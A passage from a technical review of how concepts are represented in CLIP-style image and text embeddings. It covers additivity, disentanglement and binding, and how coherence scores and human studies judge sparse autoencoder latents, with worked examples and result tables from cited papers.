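Averaging the embeddings of all red images and subtracting the average of the whole set gives an estimate of the vector for "red". This works because every shape and size occurs equally often among the red images and the blue ones, so the effects of shape and size cancel out. In an ordinary photo collection, a vector for "snow" estimated this way would also partly represent skis, because skis often appear in photos of snow.

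Suppose a set has two colours and two shapes, with these embeddings:

| Image | Additive | With an interaction |
|---|---|---|
| red cube | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| red ball | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −0.5) |
| blue cube | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −0.5) |
| blue ball | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 0.5) |

In both columns, the averages are (1, 0, 0) for red, (−1, 0, 0) for blue, (0, 1, 0) for cube and (0, −1, 0) for ball. Adding the colour and shape averages gives the exact vectors in the first column. In the second column, it gives the wrong third entry, because that entry depends on the combination of colour and shape rather than on either alone. The squared errors in the second column add up to 4 × 0.25 = 1 and the squared lengths to 4 × 2.25 = 9, so R² is 1 − 1/9 = 0.89.

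An R² well above zero can still be weak evidence that concepts add up. If the interaction grows to ±1, the four embeddings are equally far apart, and a red cube is no closer to a red ball than to a blue ball. R² is still 0.67, because a set this small has few combinations that the sums can fail to fit. With ten colours and ten shapes, unrelated random vectors would score about 0.18. An R² therefore needs to be compared with a random baseline for the same set of images.

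### Additive embeddings and conditional independence

Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, gave the general definition. They call the embeddings of a set of combinations *decomposable* if, for every combination z with the values z₁ to z_k,

$$u_z = u_{z_1} + u_{z_2} + \dots + u_{z_k}$$

Another version of *Linear Spaces of Meanings* calls the same property "linearly factored". Embeddings have this property exactly when the difference between any two of them depends only on the values that differ. For example, red cube minus blue cube must equal red ball minus blue ball.

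The vectors on the right are not unique, since adding any vector to all the colours and subtracting it from all the shapes leaves the sums unchanged. Trager and colleagues make them unique by separating out the overall average and requiring the vectors of each factor to sum to zero. Averaging then gives the closest decomposable approximation to any set of embeddings. They call the resulting vectors *ideal words*. An ideal word depends on the other values in its factor, so the vector for "red" changes if a third colour is added.

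For captions, this geometry has a meaning in terms of probabilities. CLIP's training treats the logarithm of the probability that a caption and an image belong together as a dot product plus a constant, apart from the temperature. If the embedding of "a red cube" is a sum, the dot product with an image embedding v is also a sum, and the probability is a product:

$$p(\text{red, cube}\mid \text{image}) \propto e^{\,u_{\text{red}}\cdot v}\; e^{\,u_{\text{cube}}\cdot v}$$

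Trager and colleagues prove that, if the image embeddings span the whole space, caption embeddings are decomposable exactly when the factors are conditionally independent given any image, according to the model's own probabilities. Conditional independence is a weaker requirement than the independence that ICA needs. Beaches and swimwear can often occur together, as long as, for any given image, learning that a caption mentions one doesn't change the model's probability that it mentions the other. The condition fails for a picture of a red cube beside a blue ball, because learning that a caption describes the cube makes "red" much more likely.

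Good accuracy is only indirect evidence for additivity, because additive vectors can classify well even when the original embeddings are not additive. If the most probable colour for an image is the same whatever the shape, and the most probable shape is the same whatever the colour, the additive approximation predicts the same combination as the original captions.

Trager and colleagues tested ideal words on MIT States and on UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs. They compared the ideal words with the embeddings of full captions, which name both an attribute and an object, and of captions that name only one. All figures are percentages of correct answers.

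| Text vectors | MIT States: attribute / object / both | UT Zappos: attribute / object / both |
|---|---|---|
| Full captions | 16.2 / 47.8 / 7.7 | 17.1 / 55.7 / 12.4 |
| Separate captions | 19.3 / 49.3 / 10.0 | 10.3 / 51.0 / 8.4 |
| Ideal words | 21.4 / 50.8 / 11.5 | 19.2 / 55.3 / 10.8 |

On MIT States, 360 ideal words replaced 28,175 caption embeddings and were more accurate. Ideal words also did better than the separate captions in every comparison. This is evidence against SpLiCE's assumption that a concept's direction is the embedding of its word, because averaging the word's embedding over many contexts gave a better direction.

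In the phrase "green house", the noun changes how the text encoder represents "green". When Trager and colleagues gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the sum of the ideal words for "green" and "house" instead of the phrase, it produced houses that were green in colour.

Averaging can also reduce the effect of a misleading factor. On Waterbirds, which shows land birds and water birds against land or water backgrounds, averaging the embeddings of each bird's captions over the backgrounds raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 45.3% to 64.6%. The remaining gap to the average accuracy of 88.0% shows that the background still had an effect. Most of these tests concern text embeddings, so they provide little evidence about whether an image embedding is a sum.

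### Why new combinations call for additive, perpendicular factors

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, ask what image embeddings must look like if linear classifiers are to recognise familiar concepts in new combinations. The classifiers can be text embeddings, as in zero-shot classification, or linear probes. Uselis and colleagues set three requirements:

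1. *Divisibility*: for every combination of values, some region of the embedding space receives exactly those values from the classifiers.
2. *Transferability*: classifiers trained on any permitted subset of the combinations label all the combinations correctly.
3. *Stability*: classifiers trained on different permitted subsets assign the same probabilities to every image.

They prove that, for concepts with two values each, these requirements force the embeddings to be additive and the directions of different concepts to be perpendicular. The permitted subsets can contain either just over half of all combinations, or one starting combination and, for each concept, one combination that differs from it only in that concept. Conversely, embeddings with this geometry meet the requirements.

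The proof uses the fact that gradient descent on the usual classification loss approaches the *maximum-margin* classifier, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The toy set shows what can go wrong when a colour classifier is trained on the red cube, the blue cube and the blue ball, then applied to the red ball. Positive scores mean red, and the red cube's score is set to 1.

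| Geometry | R² | Score of the unseen red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Additive and perpendicular | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of ±0.5 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
| Interaction of ±1 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| Additive, but colour and shape have a cosine of 0.6 | 1 | −0.20 |

A weak interaction makes the classifier less confident, and a strong one makes it label the red ball blue. In the last row, the embeddings are perfectly additive, but the classifier still fails because the ball's direction points partly towards blue. With no red ball among the training examples, the classifier cannot learn to correct for this.

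The theorem's stability condition requires classifiers trained on different examples to give identical probabilities. No real classifiers would do this, and Uselis and colleagues suggest relaxing the condition. They also treat the encoder as fixed while the training subsets vary, whereas CLIP's encoder was trained on one particular collection. So the theorem shows that CLIP's embeddings would have to be additive for this kind of generalisation to be perfect, not that they are additive.

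Uselis and colleagues also prove that the embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are concepts. Each two-valued concept adds one boundary to the embedding space. Five such concepts have 32 combinations, but five lines divide a plane into at most 16 regions, so two dimensions are too few. Having more values per concept doesn't raise the minimum, because all the values of a concept such as size can lie along one direction.

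This bound limits a 512-dimensional CLIP model to 512 concepts only if the classifiers must get every combination right. A network in *Toy Models of Superposition* stores five features in two dimensions, arranged as a pentagon, because most of their combinations almost never occur.

### How additive real embeddings are

Uselis and colleagues then measured additivity in the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on dSprites, MPI3D and PUG-Animal. They estimated each factor's vector by averaging. Before computing R², they kept only the part of the embedding that linear probes for the factors use and whitened it so that a few strong directions could not dominate the score.

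Both adjustments change what R² measures. In the toy set with an interaction of ±0.5, whitening gives the interaction the same weight as colour and shape, which lowers R² from 0.89 to 0.67. Probes trained on all four combinations don't use the third axis, which holds the interaction, so keeping only the part of the embedding they use would remove the interaction and raise R² to 1. The measured scores therefore describe additivity in the part of the embedding where single factors are easiest to read, and may not reflect interactions elsewhere.

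The whitened R² was 0.4 to 0.6 for the pretrained models and 0.12 to 0.42 for the random baseline, and each model beat the baseline on every set. But about half of the variance was unexplained even in the part of the embedding selected for the test, so the models are only partially additive. A decomposition into separate colours, shapes and sizes would have to leave out the unexplained variance or represent it with components for particular combinations.

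The directions of different concepts were close to perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity between 0.09 and 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions within the same concept. Random directions in such a large space are also nearly perpendicular, so an untrained encoder is a more informative comparison. Its average cosine similarity between concepts was 0.32, so training seems to separate them.

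One concept often needed more than one direction. Ordered factors such as size and position often needed no more than two dimensions, but some needed up to four. Unordered factors such as shape needed more. A method that returns one direction per component would have to split a factor that needs several dimensions among several components.

Models with more additive embeddings also generalised better. Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on another 10%. Accuracy rose with R² across the models, and an untrained encoder scored low on both. The correlation held when they trained the probes on anything from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. This agrees with the theorem, but stronger encoders may simply be better on both measures. The measures are also not fully independent, because the probes used to measure accuracy also select the part of the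 embedding in which R² is measured.

The DINO models show the same pattern, although they learn from images alone, so embeddings can be partially additive without training on captions. Additivity in CLIP therefore can't be taken as evidence that the model has organised its image embeddings around words.

All these measurements require the factor labels. Someone who has only the embeddings must also find the directions, and may fail even if the embeddings are perfectly additive. For the additive toy set, Varimax would return axes at 45 degrees that each mix colour with shape, as in the "outdoors" and "daylight" example. A sparse autoencoder might learn one latent for each of the four combinations and none for "red" alone, for the same reason that it might learn a separate latent for dalmatians.

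### Scores for single coordinates

Additivity doesn't depend on the axes of the embedding space. Rotating the space changes the vectors for "red" and "cube" but not R². *DCI scores* (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness) instead measure how the factors are distributed over the individual coordinates.

To compute them, one trains a model to predict each factor from the embedding and records how important each coordinate is for each prediction. With K factors, let P_ij be the share of coordinate i's total importance that belongs to factor j. The disentanglement of that coordinate is

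$$D_i = 1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij}$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if the coordinate matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. If there are two factors and the coordinate's importance is split 0.9 to 0.1 between them, the score is 0.53. Completeness applies the same formula to how each factor's importance is split across coordinates, and is 1 when a factor depends on a single coordinate. Informativeness measures how well the whole embedding predicts the factors.

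In the additive toy set, the first two coordinates have perfect disentanglement and completeness. After a 45-degree rotation in their plane, both scores drop to 0 because each coordinate matters equally for colour and shape, but R² is still 1. CLIP's contrastive loss doesn't fix the rotation, so the raw coordinates of CLIP embeddings can have low DCI scores even when separate concept directions exist.

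Abbasi, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2024), in *Deciphering the Role of Representation Disentanglement*, compared such scores with how well many CLIP models recognise unfamiliar combinations. They built a test set, ImageNet-AO, by prompting an image generator with 1,000 ImageNet classes combined with 140 adjectives, such as "fluffy warplane" and "straw bathtub". People then removed images in which the object or the attribute was not visible. Abbasi and colleagues also discarded combinations that appeared in the captions of several public training datasets, as well as images that closely resembled pictures in those datasets. About 60,000 images of 21,000 combinations remained.

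This design is less controlled than a complete grid. The surviving combinations cover only about a third of the possible pairs of 87 attributes and 663 objects, so the two factors are no longer balanced. OpenAI's training data are private, so the filter could not use them, and OpenAI's models may have already seen some of the combinations.

The models' zero-shot accuracy ranged from about 46% to 71%. The more accurate models tended to have higher DCI scores for both images and text, and text always scored higher than images. But the scores were low. Disentanglement for images was roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and completeness was below about 0.05. Even in the best models, each factor was spread over many coordinates, partly because a factor with 663 possible objects can't fit into one.

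Abbasi and colleagues suggest that language gives text embeddings their structure and that contrastive training passes it on to image embeddings. They argue that training increases the mutual information between the two, a measure of how much can be learned about one from the other. But mutual information stays the same when the image embeddings are rotated or their entries are mixed in any other reversible way, so maximising it can't by itself favour separate entries for objects and attributes. The additivity of DINO's embeddings also shows that image embeddings can acquire some of this structure without text.

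Abbasi and colleagues also ran an experiment on Shapes3D, a set of simple rendered scenes. They took two images that differed only in the object's colour and swapped the coordinates most important for colour until CLIP matched the image to the caption with the new colour. They also selected the 100 most important coordinates for each factor and counted how many the factors shared.

| Training data and encoder | Accuracy on new combinations | Shared coordinates | Coordinates exchanged |
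|---|---|---|---|
| LAION, ViT-L/14 | 64.6% | 2 | 40 |
| LAION, ViT-B/16 | 61.6% | 5 | 60 |
| LAION, ViT-B/32 | 61.1% | 7 | 90 |
| OpenAI, ViT-L/14 | 52.3% | 3 | 5 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/16 | 49.2% | 4 | 10 |
| OpenAI, ViT-B/32 | 47.1% | 6 | 30 |
| CC, ResNet-50 | 26.6% | 15 | 200 |
| YFCC, ResNet-50 | 12.2% | 21 | 250 |

They conclude that more accurate models need fewer exchanges. That holds among models trained on LAION and among OpenAI's models, but not when the two groups are compared. All three OpenAI models needed fewer exchanges than any LAION model, although they were less accurate. The number of exchanges seems to depend on the training data as well as on how well a model generalises.

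Abbasi and colleagues also tested addition across modalities by adding the text embedding of an adjective to an image embedding and searching for the nearest image. The retrieved image had both the original object and the new attribute in 36% of cases for the best model and 9% for the worst. So adding the text embedding of "striped" to the image embedding of an object often fails to produce the embedding of a striped version of that object.

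Earlier work suggests that disentanglement may not improve generalisation. *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023) describes two studies of variational autoencoders, an older kind of generative model, in which disentanglement was unrelated or inversely related to performance on new combinations.

In *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024) changed the representations directly instead of only measuring correlations. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour, using 16 shapes and 16 colours. They then learned a rotation that identified one subspace for shape and another for colour inside the network. When they transferred only the colour part from one object to another, the model's judgement changed as if only the colour had changed.

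These subspaces belonged to the parts of the network that process individual regions of the image, and exchanging them had more effect than chance only in the early layers, before layer 5. The result shows that the encoder can keep an object's colour and shape separate while processing the image, but it does not show that the final embedding keeps them separate.

Lepori and colleagues also trained new networks, without CLIP's weights, on images in which each shape appeared in only two colours. Forcing shape and colour into separate subspaces raised accuracy on unseen combinations from 76.0% to 86.1%, which is direct evidence that separation can help. But a different training penalty, which encouraged the network to process each object before comparing the two, raised accuracy to 92.3% without explicitly separating shape from colour. Good accuracy on unseen combinations therefore doesn't prove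 that the concepts have separate directions.

### Which attribute belongs to which object

Most of these sets show one object at a time, so the colour in an image can belong only to that object. With two objects, a model must also represent which attribute goes with which object, a task known as *binding*. A plain sum of concept vectors can't do this:

$$\text{red}+\text{cube}+\text{blue}+\text{ball}=\text{blue}+\text{cube}+\text{red}+\text{ball}$$

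The left side describes a red cube and a blue ball, and the right side describes a blue cube and a red ball. A model with such embeddings treats an image or caption as a *bag of words*, an unordered collection of concepts.

The interaction in the toy set would distinguish a scene with a red cube and a blue ball from one with a blue cube and a red ball. If the embedding of a scene is the sum of its objects' embeddings, the first scene's embedding is (0, 0, 1) and the second's is (0, 0, −1). Without the interaction, both would be zero. The part of an embedding that lowers R² can therefore be information rather than noise. Here it records which color goes with which shape, which separate components for "red" and "cube" lose.

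Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, tested whether CLIP has information about which attributes belong to which object. They first gave it images of two objects and had it choose between the correct caption and one with the attributes swapped. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR, a set of rendered geometric shapes, and 51% and 50% of the time on two sets of rendered animals.

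They then trained linear probes on images alone or text alone to predict the attribute of a given object, such as the colour of the cube. The test data contained only pairings of attribute and object that had not appeared in training. On CLEVR, the probes were correct for 96% of images and nearly all captions, and they did about as well on the animals.

A probe that could detect only which two colours were present would be right half the time, so the 12% chance rate for a choice among eight colours is too low a baseline. A better comparison comes from encoders that Koishigarina and colleagues trained to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these encoders reached 66% for images and 85% for text. CLIP's 96% for images is well above that, so its image embeddings do contain binding information. The evidence for text is weaker, because probes did well even on an encoder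 trained not to link attributes to objects.

The information becomes harder to extract as scenes get more crowded. Accuracy for images fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many, while accuracy for text stayed above 80%. In another test, a linear classifier had to detect a single red sphere among green spheres and red cubes. It was correct more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, although zero-shot classification with captions did no better than guessing.

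The two encoders thus store binding information in directions that don't match. The cosin similarities between the weights of the image and text probes were only 0.09 to 0.20. Koishigarina and colleagues left CLIP unchanged and trained a single matrix to transform the text embeddings, using captions with swapped attributes as wrong answers. The similarities rose to between 0.65 and 0.78, and accuracy at choosing between two captions for CLEVR test images rose from 58% to 95%. The gains were smaller on benchmarks with real photographs. For instance, accuracy on captions with swapped words in SugarCrepe rose from 62% to 74%. Accuracy at classifying single objects fell slightly.

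This limits what one can learn by interpreting components through text. Suppose a component of the image embeddings is active only when the cube is red. The text embedding of "a red cube" may be no closer to the component's direction than that of "a red ball", so naming the component after the nearest phrase could mislabel it. SpLiCE would have the same problem even if its word list contained "red cube". It could return the same list of concepts for a red cube with a blue ball and for a blue cube with a red ball, although a linear probe can distinguish the two image embeddings.

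## Coherence scores and human judgements of components

Controlled image sets test a few factors that researchers chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder has thousands of latents, and nobody knows beforehand what each one responds to. To find out, researchers most often look at the dozen or so images that activate a latent most strongly. If all of these images show koalas, the researchers call it a koala latent. Nearly every paper on these methods includes such images because finding them takes only a few seconds.

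### What the top images leave out

The top images are a tiny and extreme sample of those that activate a latent. A latent that is active on 1% of ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training photographs is active on about 12,800, and the top 16 are one in 800 of these. If the latent responds to dogs with a strength of about 2 and to boats with a strength of about 1, all 16 top images will show dogs, even if it is active for more boats than dogs.

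The images may also share several things at once, as the ten images of dalmatians do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) gives the example of a unit sensitive to feathers. Its top images would probably show birds, so they would also share beaks, claws and a background of greenery or blue sky. More pictures of birds would not settle which of these the unit responds to, but a picture of a feather duster might.

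Authors also choose which components to show. Kubaty and colleagues illustrate CEDAR's axes with the top images for "lure", "printer", "grandfather" and "analog". All four look coherent, but a reader can't infer much from them about the rest of the 768 axes. A random sample, or examples from the whole range of some score, would be more informative.

### A score based on image similarity

Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose such a score in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*. They use a second image encoder as a judge of similarity. It embeds every image in a collection, and s_nm is the cosine between its embeddings of images n and m. They rescale the latent's activations so that the weakest becomes 0 and the strongest 1, and call the result a_n for image n. The *monosemanticity score* is the average cosine over all pairs of images, with each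 pair weighted by the product of its two activations:

$$\text{MS}=\frac{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n\neq m} a_n a_m}$$

Suppose a collection has three images, with activations of 1, 1 and 0.2.

| Pair | Weight | Cosine | Weight × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| Sum | 1.4 | | 0.94 |

The score is 0.94/1.4 = 0.67, while a plain average of the three cosines would be 0.37. (The formula printed in the paper divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of the weights. But the paper describes the score as a weighted average and reports values of 1.00, which the printed formula could hardly produce, since the rescaling always sets at least one activation to zero.)

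Pach and colleagues trained autoencoders on ImageNet embeddings from a large CLIP model, with about 20 active latents per image. They scored coherence mainly with DINOv2, a model trained only on images. The table gives the scores for the coordinates of CLIP's final embedding and for the latents of Matryoshka autoencoders trained on it.

| Units | Number | Average score | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
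| CLIP coordinates | 768 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Latents, same size | 768 | 0.16 | 0.82 | 0.01 |
| Latents, 4 times as many | 3,072 | 0.23 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| Latents, 16 times as many | 12,288 | 0.19 | 0.91 | −0.07 |
| Latents, 64 times as many | 49,152 | 0.13 | 1.00 | −0.12 |

In the smallest autoencoder, about 90% of the latents scored higher than the original coordinates. Pach and colleagues conclude that sparse reconstruction separates concepts better even without extra dimensions.

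The comparison favours the latents over the coordinates because a dense embedding gives most images a middling value on each coordinate, which has little to do with concepts. For example, a set of 1,000 images might include 10 of koalas, with a cosine of 0.9 between any two koala images and 0.01 for every other pair. A latent with an activation of 1 for the koalas and 0 for everything else scores 0.9. A coordinate can easily be 1 for the koalas and 0.5 for the other 990 images. It has the same top images as the latent but scores 0.01, because the other 990 images make up nearly all the weight.

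A component can score high only if its activations are sparse, so the coordinates' low scores don't show that their strongest images lack a theme. Klotz and colleagues also found that the score barely differs between trained and untrained autoencoders.

As the dictionary grows, the highest scores, which are the paper's main results, rise to 1.00 in the largest dictionary, but the average peaks at 3,072 latents and then falls below that of the smallest autoencoder. A maximum over 49,152 latents is also easy to inflate. If a latent is active on only two images, its score is the cosine similarity between them, which is about 1.00 for near-duplicates and can be negative for unrelated pictures. The lowest scores fall as the highest ones rise, which fits this explanation. However, Pach and colleagues point out that the number of latents above any given score keeps growing with the dictionary, even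 though their share shrinks.

Stricter sparsity raises the average score more clearly. In a series of Matryoshka autoencoders, the average rose from 0.07 with 50 active latents per image to 0.16 with 20, 0.19 with 10 and 0.37 with one. But the share of variance in the embeddings that the autoencoders explained fell from 75% to 31% over the same range.

### Why narrow latents score higher

Suppose a latent is equally active for ten breeds of dog, and the judge's cosine similarity is 0.8 for two dogs of the same breed and 0.4 for two dogs of different breeds. The latent scores about 0.44. If feature splitting replaces it with ten latents, one per breed, each scores 0.8, although none of them detects dogs in general.

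The score also doesn't distinguish a broad concept from a mixture of concepts. Suppose a latent responds to equal numbers of parrots and pencils, with a cosine similarity of 0.9 within each group and 0 between them. It scores about 0.45, almost the same as the latent for all dogs. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) uses separate measures for these two cases. "Clarity" is how easy it is to understand the common theme of a set of examples, and "polysemanticity" is whether the examples contain several distinct meanings.

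Coherence scores also put attributes at a disadvantage. A latent that is active only for red things, such as red buses, tomatoes and dresses, can be a perfect detector of red. A judge that mainly compares objects would still give it a low score, because the objects in its images are quite different.

Pach and colleagues studied broad and narrow latents using iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of living things arranged in a biological taxonomy. They trained a Matryoshka autoencoder with nested dictionaries of 3, 16, 69, 359 and 1,536 latents, to match the numbers of kingdoms, phyla, classes, orders and families. For each pair of images among a latent's top 16, they found the depth of the smallest taxonomic group that contained both species. A depth of 2 means the two species share a phylum but not a class, and a depth of 4 means they share an order but not a family.

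| Latents added at this level | Intended to match | Average depth | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| first 3 | kingdoms | 3.33 | 0.06 |
| next 13 | phyla | 2.92 | 0.08 |
| next 53 | classes | 3.85 | 0.09 |
| next 290 | orders | 3.86 | 0.16 |
| last 1,177 | families | 4.06 | 0.24 |

The abstract on the authors' page describes the match with the taxonomy as good, but the trend is weak. Depth increases by less than one level from the first group to the last, and the top images of the latents intended for kingdoms are more closely related than those of the latents intended for phyla. The top images may make the broad latents look narrower than they are, since a latent for all animals could have 16 birds at the top of its list. The rising scores fit the dog example better than they fit a ranking by quality, since the later latents score higher partly because they cover less.

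Several latents can also share one concept. To check that latents respond to different things, Pach and colleagues compared the top 16 training images of every pair of latents in a dictionary of 12,288. About 16,000 of the 75 million pairs shared an image. This is weak evidence that the latents differ, because lists of 16 images drawn at random from 1.28 million would overlap about as often. Even two latents for the same ImageNet class, which has about 1,300 photographs, would share a top image only 18% of the time if their rankings of those photographs were independent.

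### Agreement between the score and people

Pach and colleagues tested their score against the judgements of 71 people, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, on 1,000 pairs of units. The units were CLIP coordinates and autoencoder latents from CLIP and SigLIP. Each question showed a grid of the top 16 images for each unit in a pair and asked, "Which set of images looks more similar and focused on the same thing?" Three people answered each question. The table shows how often the majority chose the unit with the higher score, where guessing would give 50%.

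| Difference between the scores (DINOv2) | Pairs | Agreement, DINOv2 as judge | Agreement, CLIP as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | 126 | 56% | 60% |
| 0.2–0.3 | 116 | 71% | 74% |
| 0.4–0.5 | 116 | 85% | 87% |
| 0.6–0.7 | 122 | 94% | 94% |
| 0.8–0.9 | 63 | 100% | 100% |

The main text gives slightly different figures, with 93.5% for the widest gap and 79% overall. The overall figure comes from pairs chosen so that small and large gaps were equally common. In an actual dictionary, the scores average about 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.19, so two latents picked at random will often differ by less than 0.2. People agreed with the score in only 56 to 66% of such cases. The score is therefore good at separating very coherent latents from incoherent ones but poor at ranking typical latents.

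The participants judged how alike the 16 images that most strongly activate a latent were, which is the same kind of evidence researchers use. Their answers show that the judge's similarity ratings are close to human ones. However, the participants did not name the theme the images shared, and they saw no images that activate the latent weakly and no examples of the concept that it misses. The study therefore can't show that a high-scoring latent detects a concept reliably.

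A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model under test. A CLIP latent might respond both to iPads and to Materzyńska and colleagues' apple with an "iPad" label, and a CLIP judge would tend to find these images similar and raise the latent's score. DINOv2 learned without captions, so it is less likely to make this mistake, but it could make the opposite one and score a latent too low. For example, a judge without any training on language may miss what connects the images that activate Goh and colleagues' spider neuron, though a person sees it at once. DINOv2 and CLIP matched human judgements about equally often in the study, so such cases seem too rare to affect the average much, but they could still decide the score of an individual latent.

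The scale of the scores also depends on the judge. With a smaller CLIP model as judge instead of DINOv2, the large CLIP model's coordinates averaged 0.48 rather than 0.01, and the latents about 0.6 rather than 0.2. Because CLIP embeddings lie in a narrow cone, a score of 0.5 is high when DINOv2 is the judge but near the bottom of the range when CLIP is.

### A score based on the latents themselves

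In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) score latents without a judge. They describe each image by the set of latents active on it, counting a latent as active when its activation exceeds its average in training. To score a latent, they sample up to 1,000 pairs of images on which it is active. For each pair, they divide the number of latents active on both images by the number active on at least one, then average the results. They call this the Tversky Monosemanticity Score, after the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of similarity in terms of shared and distinctive features.

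Suppose a latent for wings is active on three images:

- a bird with the active latents wings, beak and feathers
- a bird with wings, beak and sky
- an aeroplane with wings, engine and runway

The two birds share two of four latents, a score of 0.5. Each bird shares only one of five with the aeroplane, a score of 0.2. The latent's score is the average over the three pairs, 0.3. Without the aeroplane it would be 0.5, even though "wings" correctly describes all three pictures. A latent scores higher when its images have similar contexts, and Filus and Pokuciński state the assumption behind this, that a latent for bird wings should often occur together with beaks and feathers. A component that merges birds with their usual surroundings could therefore score higher than one that separates them.

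Filus and Pokuciński trained 18 autoencoders for each of DINOv3, CLIP and BLIP2, another vision-language model, on embeddings of images from a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They also computed the earlier score, mostly with each model as the judge of its own latents. CLIP's latents were the most coherent in all 18 settings by that score. By the new score, CLIP's were the most coherent in 13 settings and BLIP2's in 5, and the gaps between models were much smaller. They attribute the difference to the narrow cone. The average cosine between two images was 0.52 for CLIP, 0.33 for BLIP2 and 0.07 for DINOv3, which is the same order as the earlier scores. This is a convincing reason not to compare models by a score that uses a different judge for each.

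The two scores also rank latents within one model differently. For DINOv3, the rank correlation between them was above 0.75 in 16 of the 18 autoencoders. For CLIP with the BatchTopK rule, it depended on the number of active latents:

| Active latents per image | Correlation between the scores | Cosine of rebuilt and original embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22–0.35 | 0.74–0.76 |
| 32 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.88–0.91 |
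| 64 | 0.87–0.90 | 0.94 |

The cone can't fully explain the disagreement between the scores. It adds roughly the same amount to every cosine, which raises all the latents' scores but hardly changes their order, and all three rows use CLIP for scoring. The disagreement is largest for the autoencoders that reconstruct the embeddings least accurately.

In one example from DINOv3, the earlier score ranked a latent that mixed animals, textures, boats and food above one that mixed islands and musical instruments. The new score reversed the order, giving the first latent 0.05 and the second 0.12. The new order seems right, but neither latent tracks a single concept.

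The new score has its own artefact, because two images that share only the latent being scored count for less when each has more active latents. Such a pair counts 1/19 (0.05) with 10 active latents per image and 1/127 (0.008) with 64. This may explain some of the higher scores that Filus and Pokuciński found for TopK autoencoders with 10 active latents. They compared their score with the earlier one and with the variance of the embeddings within each latent's images, but not with human judgements.

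### Predicting the response to new images

Zimmermann and colleagues used a more demanding test, in which people had to predict the responses of ordinary units inside the network, without an autoencoder. Participants saw nine images that activate a unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then had to decide which of two new images activates it more. Someone who understands what the unit responds to should get this right, while guessing is right 50% of the time.

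The study covered nine vision models, including two CLIP models, with about 84 randomly chosen units per model and 30 participants per unit. In the easiest version, where the two further images also came from the extremes, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. The CLIP models, trained on 400 million captioned images, did no better than models trained on about a million images.

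For a CLIP model and one other model, the researchers then made the task harder by using images that activated each unit less strongly. Accuracy dropped sharply between the most strongly activating images and those at the 99th percentile, which still activate the unit more strongly than 99% of the collection. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. The units that people understood well in the easy version were not reliably the ones they understood in the harder versions. The activations had a single peak with a smooth tail, so the weaker images did not form a separate group.

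This is the best evidence here on what top images leave out, since it shows that people can see a theme and still fail to predict most of a unit's behaviour. The results may not carry over to sparse latents, which are inactive on most images and were designed to be easier to interpret, but the same task would work for them without changes. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) uses this kind of human accuracy as the standard for checking an automatic index of interpretability.

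Coherence scores and human judgements both suggest that components are easier to interpret in later layers of CLIP. Zimmermann and colleagues found this clearly for units in both CLIP models they studied, but the pattern was much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet. Pach and colleagues found that the average coherence score for one type of autoencoder rose from 0.04 after layer 11 of CLIP to 0.20 after layer 22. These scores rely on DINOv2 and may be too low for early latents that represent colours or textures, but the prediction task with human participants did not use DINOv2.

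### Judging lists of concepts

Kubaty and colleagues asked people about the words attached to components rather than about the images. They compared CEDAR, which rotates the embedding, with a Matryoshka autoencoder. The embeddings came from CoCa, a relative of CLIP that also generates captions.

In one study, 23 participants saw eight images, each with two lists of five concepts, one from CEDAR and one from the autoencoder, and rated their preference on a five-point scale. They preferred CEDAR's lists more often, whether the preference was slight or strong. In another study, 22 participants saw eight images, each with six concepts, three from each method, in random order, and selected all the relevant ones. They usually selected two or three of CEDAR's concepts, such as "trees", "water" and "boat", but at most one of the autoencoder's.

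A further study, with a different captioning model, asked 21 participants to rate captions for ten images. The captions were generated from the full embeddings, from embeddings sparsified by CEDAR, and from embeddings sparsified without rotation. CEDAR's captions came close to those from the full embeddings, while most of the captions without rotation did not describe the image. This supports CEDAR's choice of axes, because the two sparse versions differ only in the rotation. It shows that a few axes together preserve the content of an image, but they could do so even if each axis mixed several concepts.

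The randomised order and hidden method names make the comparisons fair, but eight images are a small sample however many people judge them. The studies that used concept lists also test a component and its name together. For a photograph of a dog, the autoencoder's list in the paper includes "marley", while CEDAR's includes "dog", "husky" and "wolf". Most people would reject "marley" as irrelevant, but Marley is the name of the dog in a popular film, so the latent may respond well to dogs and have a poor name. Conversely, participants would accept "dog" for this photograph even if the axis were also active for cats.

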